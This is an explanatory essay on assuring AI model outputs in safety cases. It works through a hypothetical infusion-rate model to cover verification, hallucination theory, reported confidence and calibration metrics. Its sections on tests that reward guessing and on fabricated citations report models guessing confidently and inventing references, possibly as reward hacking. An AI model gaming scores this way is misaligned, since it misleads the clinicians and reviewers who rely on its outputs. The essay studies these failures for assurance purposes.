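# Plausibility, Confidence and Verified Correctness: Assuring AI Model Outputs in Safety Cases

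## What a safety case is and what it means for an output to be correct

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and medical devices. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had mostly prescribed rules and checked that operators complied. Under the new approach, the regulator set goals and the operator had to argue that the plant met them. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after a series of disasters in the late 1980s, including the Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

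AI developers and regulators are now trying out safety cases for systems that contain AI models. These models readily produce fluent answers and, on request, statements of how likely those answers are to be right. Whether the fluency or the statements can count in a safety case as evidence that an answer is correct depends on the meanings of "evidence" and "correct", which safety engineering defines fairly exactly.

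### Hazards, claims and evidence

For medical devices, the basic definitions come from the ISO standard *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude that if we take the severity of a harm as given, we limit the risk by bounding how often the system fails. They would call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will cause the harm no more than, say, once in a million uses.

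An infusion pump delivers fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these pumps and, in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case for each new or modified pump. FDA divides a safety case into three elements. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is information such as test data, analysis, established scientific facts or expert opinion. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim and explains why the evidence is enough.

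A manufacturer might claim that a pump delivers within 5% of the programmed rate. The evidence could be bench measurements. The argument would have to explain why the bench resembles a hospital ward and why the tested rates cover the ones nurses will use. Without that explanation, the measurements are still accurate, but nobody can tell what they support. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a claim to be a statement that is either true or false, which rules out "the model performs well" unless the task and measure are specified. In a full safety case, claims like these support broader ones, up to a single claim that the system is acceptably safe.

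### A hypothetical infusion-pump system

Suppose a hospital wants to automate the step from a doctor's order to a pump setting. The doctor orders dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. An AI model takes the order, the patient's recorded weight and the concentration on the bag's label, and proposes a rate in millilitres per hour. The system and its numbers are hypothetical, but FDA lists over-delivery among the system hazards of infusion pumps. Its examples of causes include a user entering the wrong drug concentration or striking a key twice.

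The arithmetic for this order is short:

rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg/mL)

For a patient of 70 kg and a bag with 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the rate is 5 × 70 × 60 ÷ 1,600, or about 13.1 mL/h. If the model's output is 131 mL/h and the pump starts at that rate, the patient receives ten times the intended dose. The hazard here is an overdose, and a dangerous setting is one that would cause a harmful overdose if used. The hospital's target is at most one dangerous setting in 100,000 orders. A hospital with 200 orders a day would process 73,000 a year, so a system that just met the target would propose a dangerous setting about three times in four years.

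The target covers only dangerous errors. A rate of 12.9 mL/h is wrong by the formula but would hardly matter to the patient. How far a rate can exceed the ordered dose before it becomes dangerous depends on the drug, and the hospital has to set that limit before anyone can count failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for medical advice from AI models. Because wrong statements that direct treatment or convey urgency can carry far more risk than other factual errors, it proposes an evaluation that scores risky language and not correctness. That evaluation would be of little use here, because every infusion rate is an instruction to treat, and a harmless rate may differ from a lethal one only in the position of the decimal point.

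The model in the example is a language model, a neural network that takes a sequence of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, a fragment of a word, or a few digits). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. It produces the rate "13.1 mL/h" this way, one token at a time. Training adjusts the network's parameters, first to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then usually to favour answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody builds such a model line by line to a full specification of its behaviour, and that developers discover much of what it can do only after training. Further training can make correct rates far more common, and a model may write out the multiplication before it gives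 the result. But the program has no separate step that compares the finished rate with the formula, unless engineers add one.

### Correctness, verification and validation

The rate of 13.1 mL/h is correct with respect to the formula, and it makes little sense to call it correct without some such standard. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines a requirement as any need or expectation for a system, and a specification as a document that states requirements, usually with the means and criteria for checking conformance. The formula is the core of a specification for the infusion system. A complete specification would also state how to round, set a maximum rate for each drug, and define the right output when the patient's weight is missing. These details affect which output is correct. If the pump accepts only whole numbers and the specification requires rounding down,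 the correct rate is 13 mL/h rather than 13.1.

Verification means showing that an output or a system satisfies its specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what people need in the real setting. Suppose a clerk has entered the patient's weight in pounds, so the record shows 154 instead of 70. The formula then gives 28.9 mL/h. This output passes verification because it is the rate the specification calls for, but it delivers more than double the intended dose. Checking the output against the formula would not reveal the mistake. The hospital has to find out that its records mix units and then change the specification, for example by requiring a unit with every weight.

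Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot. In another paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones on the same limit. Jones says that mathematics can prove at most that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that whether the specification does anything useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument." The distinction is less clear in practice. The FDA also counts as validation the confirmation that software consistently fulfils its requirements, which depends heavily on verification, and it observes that many software engineering articles and textbooks use the two terms interchangeably.

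In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, three verification tasks remain after engineers have validated the requirements: intent, correctness and innocuity. The names come from the Overarching Properties, a scheme for approving aircraft systems that grew out of workshops sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway trace the three properties to a long-standing aim of safety standards, which is that engineers should specify a product properly and the product should do everything in its specification and nothing it shouldn't.

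Intent concerns the step from requirements to specification. In the example, the requirement is that the patient receives the dose the doctor ordered, and the specification is the formula and its accompanying rules. To establish intent, an engineer shows that a pump running at the specified rate would deliver the ordered dose, assuming that the weight is in kilograms, the label matches the contents of the bag and the pump runs at the rate shown on its screen. Checking whether those assumptions hold on the ward is again part of validation.

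An implementation is correct if, for every order the system may meet, it produces the rate that the specification requires. If a conventional program computed the rate, an engineer could read the few lines that do the multiplication or prove a theorem about them, but a language model has no such lines. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand current AI models well enough to rule out faults, so they prefer to put simpler components around a model rather than rest a safety claim on the model itself.

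Innocuity requires that any part of the implementation that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effects. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who need a few trigonometric functions and include a whole software library to get them. A language model presents the same problem on a far larger scale. The hospital needs one number but installs a component that can output any text, including an extra dose that nobody ordered. An interface that accepts a single number and discards everything else would remove most of that problem.

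A system can be shown to have one of these properties without the others. The case studies that Daw and Holloway collect include a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data did not fully represent real conditions, but they did establish innocuity. That result is tolerable for a monitor whose mistakes do no damage. The same argument would not work for the infusion system, because the rate that the hospital asks for can itself hurt the patient.

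All three tasks concern the system across its whole range of orders, whereas a nurse at the bedside sees one output. The rate in that output may be correct even if the system fails on one order in fifty, or wrong even if the system meets its target. The results also apply only to the version the engineers examined. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those, a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect. Lee and colleagues warn that a hospital that rents its language model from another company may not even learn of such a change.

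### Three meanings of "confidence"

A single page about the infusion system might contain three percentages, each with the word "confidence" next to it.

One comes from the model, which outputs "97% confident" beside the rate of 13.1 mL/h. This is reported confidence, and it is about one output. The model may generate it as tokens, as it does the rate, or a program may compute it from the token probabilities. If it is well calibrated, 97% of the outputs that carry this figure are correct. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of language models for medical reasoning, reports that such systems often judge their own reliability poorly.

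Another comes from statistics. The hospital runs about 300,000 test orders, finds no dangerous setting among them, and concludes "with 95% confidence" that the rate of dangerous settings is below one in 100,000. The 95% is the confidence level of that bound and describes the test procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would find no dangerous settings less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting its target. To calculate that chance, somebody has to judge what it was before the test.

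The last comes from an assessor, who reads the whole safety case and judges it 80% likely that the system will propose at most one dangerous setting in 100,000 orders. That 80% is assurance confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that the claim is true. They stress that it is a judgement and not a measured frequency, although assessors can combine it with measurements. The assessor in the example may accept the test result and still have some doubt about the claim, perhaps because the test orders were neater than the ones that tired doctors write at night.

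Assurance confidence is separate from any probability in the claim itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can add "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process, even when the forecast is itself a probability. Similarly, "one in 100,000" is part of the hospital's claim, and the assessor's 80% is confidence in that claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, also allows absolute claims, where the only probability is the assessor's estimate that the claim is true.

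Converting any of the three percentages into another requires further argument. If the hospital switched to a model that printed "99.9% confident" beside every rate, the old test result would no longer apply, and the assessor would not yet have a reason to go above 80%. At the bedside, a nurse or a program has one order and one proposed rate, perhaps with a percentage beside it, and must either start the pump or hold it. Which observations about that output would justify acting on it?

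## Why a plausible output is weak evidence of a correct one

A feature of an output is evidence that the output is correct only if correct outputs have it more often than wrong ones do. By this standard, plausibility, meaning how much an output reads like a correct one to someone who has not checked it, is weak evidence. If the correct rate is 13.1 mL/h, a wrong answer of 131 mL/h still has the right unit, and the model can show equally tidy working for it.

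### Evidential weight

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

evidential weight = P(observation if the output is correct) ÷ P(observation if the output is wrong)

If the weight is 1, the observation is equally common for correct and incorrect outputs, so it isn't evidence either way. To apply the weight, we convert the probability that the output is correct to odds and multiply them by the weight.

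Suppose the model in the hospital example proposes the correct rate for 95% of orders. Before anyone looks at a particular output, the odds that it is correct are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Suppose also that 99% of correct outputs and 97% of wrong ones read fluently. The weight of fluency is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. A nurse who sees a fluent output can raise the odds that it is correct from 19 to 1 to about 19.4 to 1, or the probability from 95% to about 95.1%.

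Now suppose the hospital has a check that passes every correct output and only 1% of wrong ones. Its weight is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, so the odds rise to 1,900 to 1 and the probability to about 99.95%. Counts give the same result. Of 10,000 outputs, 9,500 are correct and 500 are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 485 are fluent, but only 5 pass the check. Even this check might be too weak for the hospital's target of one dangerous setting in 100,000 orders. If every wrong output were dangerous, the check could miss at most one wrong output in 5,000.

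Garbled text is stronger evidence of an error than fluent text is of a correct output. In the same example, 95 correct outputs and 15 wrong ones are garbled, so a garbled output has only an 86% chance of being correct, and a nurse would have some reason to hold the pump. But a nurse who held the pump only for garbled outputs would catch just 15 of the 500 wrong rates.

An experienced nurse might also reject 131 mL/h at a glance because it is far above the usual range for dopamine. The nurse would be roughly checking the rate against known doses, not judging how the output reads. This check is better evidence of correctness than fluency is, though it would probably miss a rate of 20 mL/h.

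### Why wrong outputs are fluent

The 99% and 97% are made up, but there are good reasons to expect the two figures to be close. Grammar, units and the layout of a calculation recur throughout a model's training text, so the model learns them well. A particular fact may appear there once or not at all, so the model can get it wrong in an answer that still looks plausible. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of where they come from. Its main idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from errors.

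They start with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. They then define a classification test. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and half are random draws from E, and a classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can be turned into such a classifier: label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and let err_iiv be the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then:

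err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that the standard training objective favours it, because if δ were not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve the model's score on that objective.

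The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier labels an error as valid, the model has given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier labels valid texts as errors, those texts lie below the threshold, and together they can receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability. But a calibrated model must put about the right total probability below the threshold, so whatever the valid texts there don't receive goes to errors.

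For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier got 10% of the items wrong and δ were 1%, the model would generate errors at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also derive a simpler estimate for facts with no pattern to learn. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to give a wrong date for at least about 20% of all birthdays. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

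The theorem is limited to plausible texts, so it assumes fluency and explains why some fluent texts are wrong. It also needs somebody to define the errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 theorem works for any set of errors, so a hospital could define them by its own specification.

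The theorem also does not make errors inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, which the first stage of training, text prediction, tends to produce. Engineers could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the training text.

An infusion rate follows from a formula, so calculating one is more like counting letters, another example that Kalai and colleagues discuss, than recalling an arbitrary fact like a birthday. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but the infusion system would still need arbitrary facts, such as the concentration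 of an unlabelled bag that the hospital's own pharmacy mixed.

### Tests that reward guessing

After the first stage, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that fluent errors persist through this later training because the tests developers care about reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

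In the infusion example, suppose the patient's weight is missing and the specification requires the output "weight missing". A model could instead fill in 70 kg, a common adult weight, and output 13.1 mL/h. A test that counts only correct rates would give this guess a point whenever the patient happens to weigh 70 kg, but using the guessed rate on the ward is dangerous, especially if the patient is a child.

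Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is t/(1−t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 4.5, or −4.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple remedy, withholding the answer if two attempts at a question disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%. It also reduced correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or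 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models without the remedy scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the error rate it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for its effects in invented references. The study tested twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models that had been through only the first stage of training and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not, overall, in the others. Naboulsi also built a scoring model that used surface features of citations but had no information about whether the cited works existed.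 It scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations.

Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven." Fabrication did not rise most on the questions where the theory predicted it would, and models that simply follow instructions would also produce more references when asked for them. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to settle the cause. Whatever the cause, a reference makes an answer look better supported whether or not the cited work exists, and readers have to search for the work to find out if it does.

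### Invented phrases in Whisper transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, has made fluent errors of this kind when transcribing audio. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran it on recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder, and with a comparison group. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they added violence or false personal details. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that one transcript contained a medicine that does not exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

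The same news report described a Whisper-based tool that tens of thousands of clinicians were using to transcribe consultations. Its maker, Nabla, deleted the original audio. The 1% comes from research interviews, many of them with people whose speech has long pauses, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in clinics. But the case shows why it matters to have something to compare an output with. A doctor who can't check the transcript against the recording must rely on memory, or on an invented sentence being odd enough to notice.

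### If the model is nearly always right

For many purposes, it is reasonable to rely on a current model's fluent answers because of the model's overall accuracy on the task. The fluency of a particular answer adds almost no further evidence that it is correct.

Suppose that a better model proposes the correct rate for 99.9% of orders. With the same weight of 1.02, a fluent output has a 99.902% chance of being correct, so fluency adds only 0.002 percentage points. The hospital needs to measure the model's accuracy on orders like the ones its doctors write. If the test orders were neater than real ones, and the model is right for only 90% of orders written at night, a fluent output on the night shift has about a 90.2% chance of being correct. The night outputs may read just as well as the others, in which case a nurse who judges by fluency would not notice the lower accuracy.

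Better models may make fluency less informative. Old language models often produced ungrammatical text, which a reader could take as a warning. Kalai and colleagues note that the best current models rarely output nonsense. When the garbled errors disappear, the remaining errors are mostly fluent, so the weight of fluency as evidence moves closer to 1.

High accuracy alone is also not enough for a safety case. At 99.9% accuracy, a hospital with 200 orders a day would still get a wrong rate about every five days. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that makes AI systems more reliable, but say it "does not amount to assurance" without a justified bound on failures.

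### Is it "bullshit"?

Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes the liar, who cares what is true and tries to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They object that "hallucination" suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the system produces text that looks right without any concern for truth, even when the text is true. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to deceive. They are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces "hard" bullshit, which does require that intention.

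One reply is that Frankfurt was describing people. We can blame a person who doesn't care about the truth, since they could have cared, but it is less clear what indifference means for a program that may have no attitudes. Another reply is that the description of the technology is incomplete. Developers train models partly on whether their answers are correct, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations helped to predict whether its statements were accurate. If so, the process that produces the text is at least partly sensitive to truth. Hicks and colleagues could answer that a process can be sensitive to truth without being concerned about it, as a thermometer is sensitive to heat.

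Who is right matters little for a safety case. If a careful clerk and an indifferent program made the same errors and wrote equally well, their outputs would give a nurse equally weak evidence. The word "bullshit" is a useful reminder that the same process produces true and false outputs, but the hospital cannot infer from it how often the outputs are false.

### How readers respond to fluent text

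The weight of fluency has been an assumption so far, but several experiments have measured something close to it by asking people to judge answers they could not easily check.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

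In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers rated answers with longer explanations as more likely to be correct, but they became no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When they chose a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a current model is wrong. It does show how poorly people detect errors by reading.

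Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a newer model, DeepSeek R1, and harder questions. They showed high-school graduates answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and paid them a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answer. The table gives the share of answers that each group accepted, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. The last column gives the evidential weight of a reader's acceptance.

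| Shown with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues describe the reasoning texts and the one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". An explanation in favour of the answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of correct ones by more. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. With about 200 judgements in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Every weight in the table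 is small. If a weight of 1.4 carried over to the hospital's model, a reader's approval would raise the probability that a rate is correct from 95% to about 96%.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after they saw an AI system's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's rating scale. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the difference. Explanations made them follow it more, but much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result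 of a planned test.

Experts can do much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations, and then made a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% before seeing the AI answers to 81.7% afterwards, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of cases. When the two systems disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one as the tournament went on.

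These players had advantages that a nurse checking an infusion rate may lack. They knew the subject, had already worked out their own answer, and could see over many questions which systems tended to be right. Ratings of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was correct 76% of the time, but the players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Whether the explanation pointed to specific clues in the question, which a player could look up, helped predict both the correctness of the answer and the players' choices. Whether a nurse's review of each rate would be an adequate safeguard depends on similar things, including what the nurse can compare the rate with.

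Steyvers and colleagues also found that the models' token probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones better than readers did. The probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, while readers' estimates did so 59% to 60% of the time. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the probabilities, with "I am not sure" attached to improbable answers and "I am sure" to probable ones, readers' estimates became more accurate and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the questions did not improve.

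## What a model's reported confidence is and how calibration is measured

Suppose the infusion system prints "95% confident" beside a rate. Engineers could have computed that number from the model's token probabilities, asked the model to write it, estimated it from activity inside the network, or run the model several times and counted how often the answers agreed. These methods can give different numbers for the same output, and they need different kinds of access to the model. To check how good the numbers are, engineers compare the reported confidence with outputs already marked correct or wrong against the specification.

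### Token probabilities

Suppose the model produces "13.1" as the tokens "13", "." and "1", with probabilities of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.96. Their product, about 0.91, is the probability of the whole sequence. Longer answers tend to have lower products because they have more factors, so engineers often use the geometric mean, which is about 0.97 here. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several such variants and shows that, for the same answers, the choice of measurement can change whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better.

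All of these are probabilities of text. If the model writes out its multiplication before the result, it may give the final tokens a probability close to 1 because they repeat a number already in the working. Their probability would be just as high if the working had used the wrong weight.

A hospital can read every token probability if it runs a model on its own computers, but may not be able to if it rents one. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove requests for token log-probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which is not possible with two of the models the guide covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores such requests.

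### Confidence stated in words

Any model that can answer a question can also state a confidence, which researchers can collect using only the model's output. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked for an answer to each multiple-choice question and a probability from 0 to 100, and a program read both from the text. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1.

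Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered a model's internal activity at chosen positions to see where its stated confidence came from. They found that a confidence signal forms around the answer, is present at the first position after it, and feeds into the number the model later writes. The signal accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how fluent the answer was, although this doesn't establish how often it is right.

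A model's reported confidence also depends on how the question is put. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models passed in about 27% of the cases where they had given a number of 90 or more. The highest correlation between any two of the formats was about 0.25.

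Another limitation is that models report few distinct confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values, and reported exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the outputs and left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98% accuracy, an engineer would have had to move to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%.

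Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over the digits the model might have written. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3 as the first digit, and is certain of "5" as the second, the confidence becomes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92. With these finer values, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98% accuracy. But the method needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable when an engineer has to rely on stated confidence.

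### Estimates from internal activations

For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the output is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that the estimates fit outputs already marked correct or wrong. The hospital would need access to the model's internals and a set of marked infusion orders.

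A probe may pick up something other than the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. On questions of factual recall, even probes on very early layers did better than chance, but in 9 of 11 tests they did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question. These early probes may have learned which kinds of question are hard. Such a probe can still be useful, but one trained on one hospital's orders might not work on another's.

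Many confidence methods cannot be used on rented models because of the access they require. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) evaluates 27 confidence methods for medical consultations. Only 11 work from the model's output alone, and the other 16 need token probabilities or activations.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct outputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

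P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Suppose the hospital has 100 marked outputs. The system reported a confidence of 0.95 for 60 of them, and 54 of those are correct. It reported 0.70 for the other 40, and 28 of those are correct. The confidence of 0.70 matches the fraction of outputs that are correct (28 ÷ 40 = 0.70), but the confidence of 0.95 is too high, because only 90% of those outputs are correct (54 ÷ 60 = 0.90).

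Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number. An engineer sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the hospital, this is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70|, or 0.03. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.05 here. Neither figure shows whether confidence is too high or too low. Michael and colleagues find this by subtracting accuracy from average confidence. The hospital system's average confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.82, so it is overconfident by 0.03.

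A system with the same 82 correct outputs could instead report 0.82 for all 100. Its calibration error would be zero, but the reported confidence would give a nurse no information about which 18 outputs are wrong. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) describes a forecaster in the Netherlands who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day. These forecasts are roughly calibrated but not very useful.

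The same thing can make a very accurate model look well calibrated. If the hospital's model were right for 99.9% of orders and reported 100% confidence every time, its ECE would be only 0.001, yet it would report every wrong rate with full confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

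### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example, each correct output at 0.95 contributes 0.05², and each wrong one contributes 0.95². The whole sum is

(54 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95² + 28 × 0.30² + 12 × 0.70²) ÷ 100 = 0.1395

A system that always reports 0.82 has a Brier score of 0.1476, which is worse despite its perfect calibration.

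The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If an output has probability q of being correct and the reported confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q.

The score also splits into three parts:

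Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, so lower is better. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05², or 0.0015. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy of 0.82, which is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12², or 0.0096. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.1476. Combining the three gives 0.0015 − 0.0096 + 0.1476, which is 0.1395 again. The sum is exact here because every output in a group has the same confidence.

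The system that always reports 0.82 has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. Because this term changes with accuracy, a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the term's value. At 99.9% accuracy, the uncertainty term is about 0.001, so confidence can have a tiny Brier score even if it contains no information about individual outputs.

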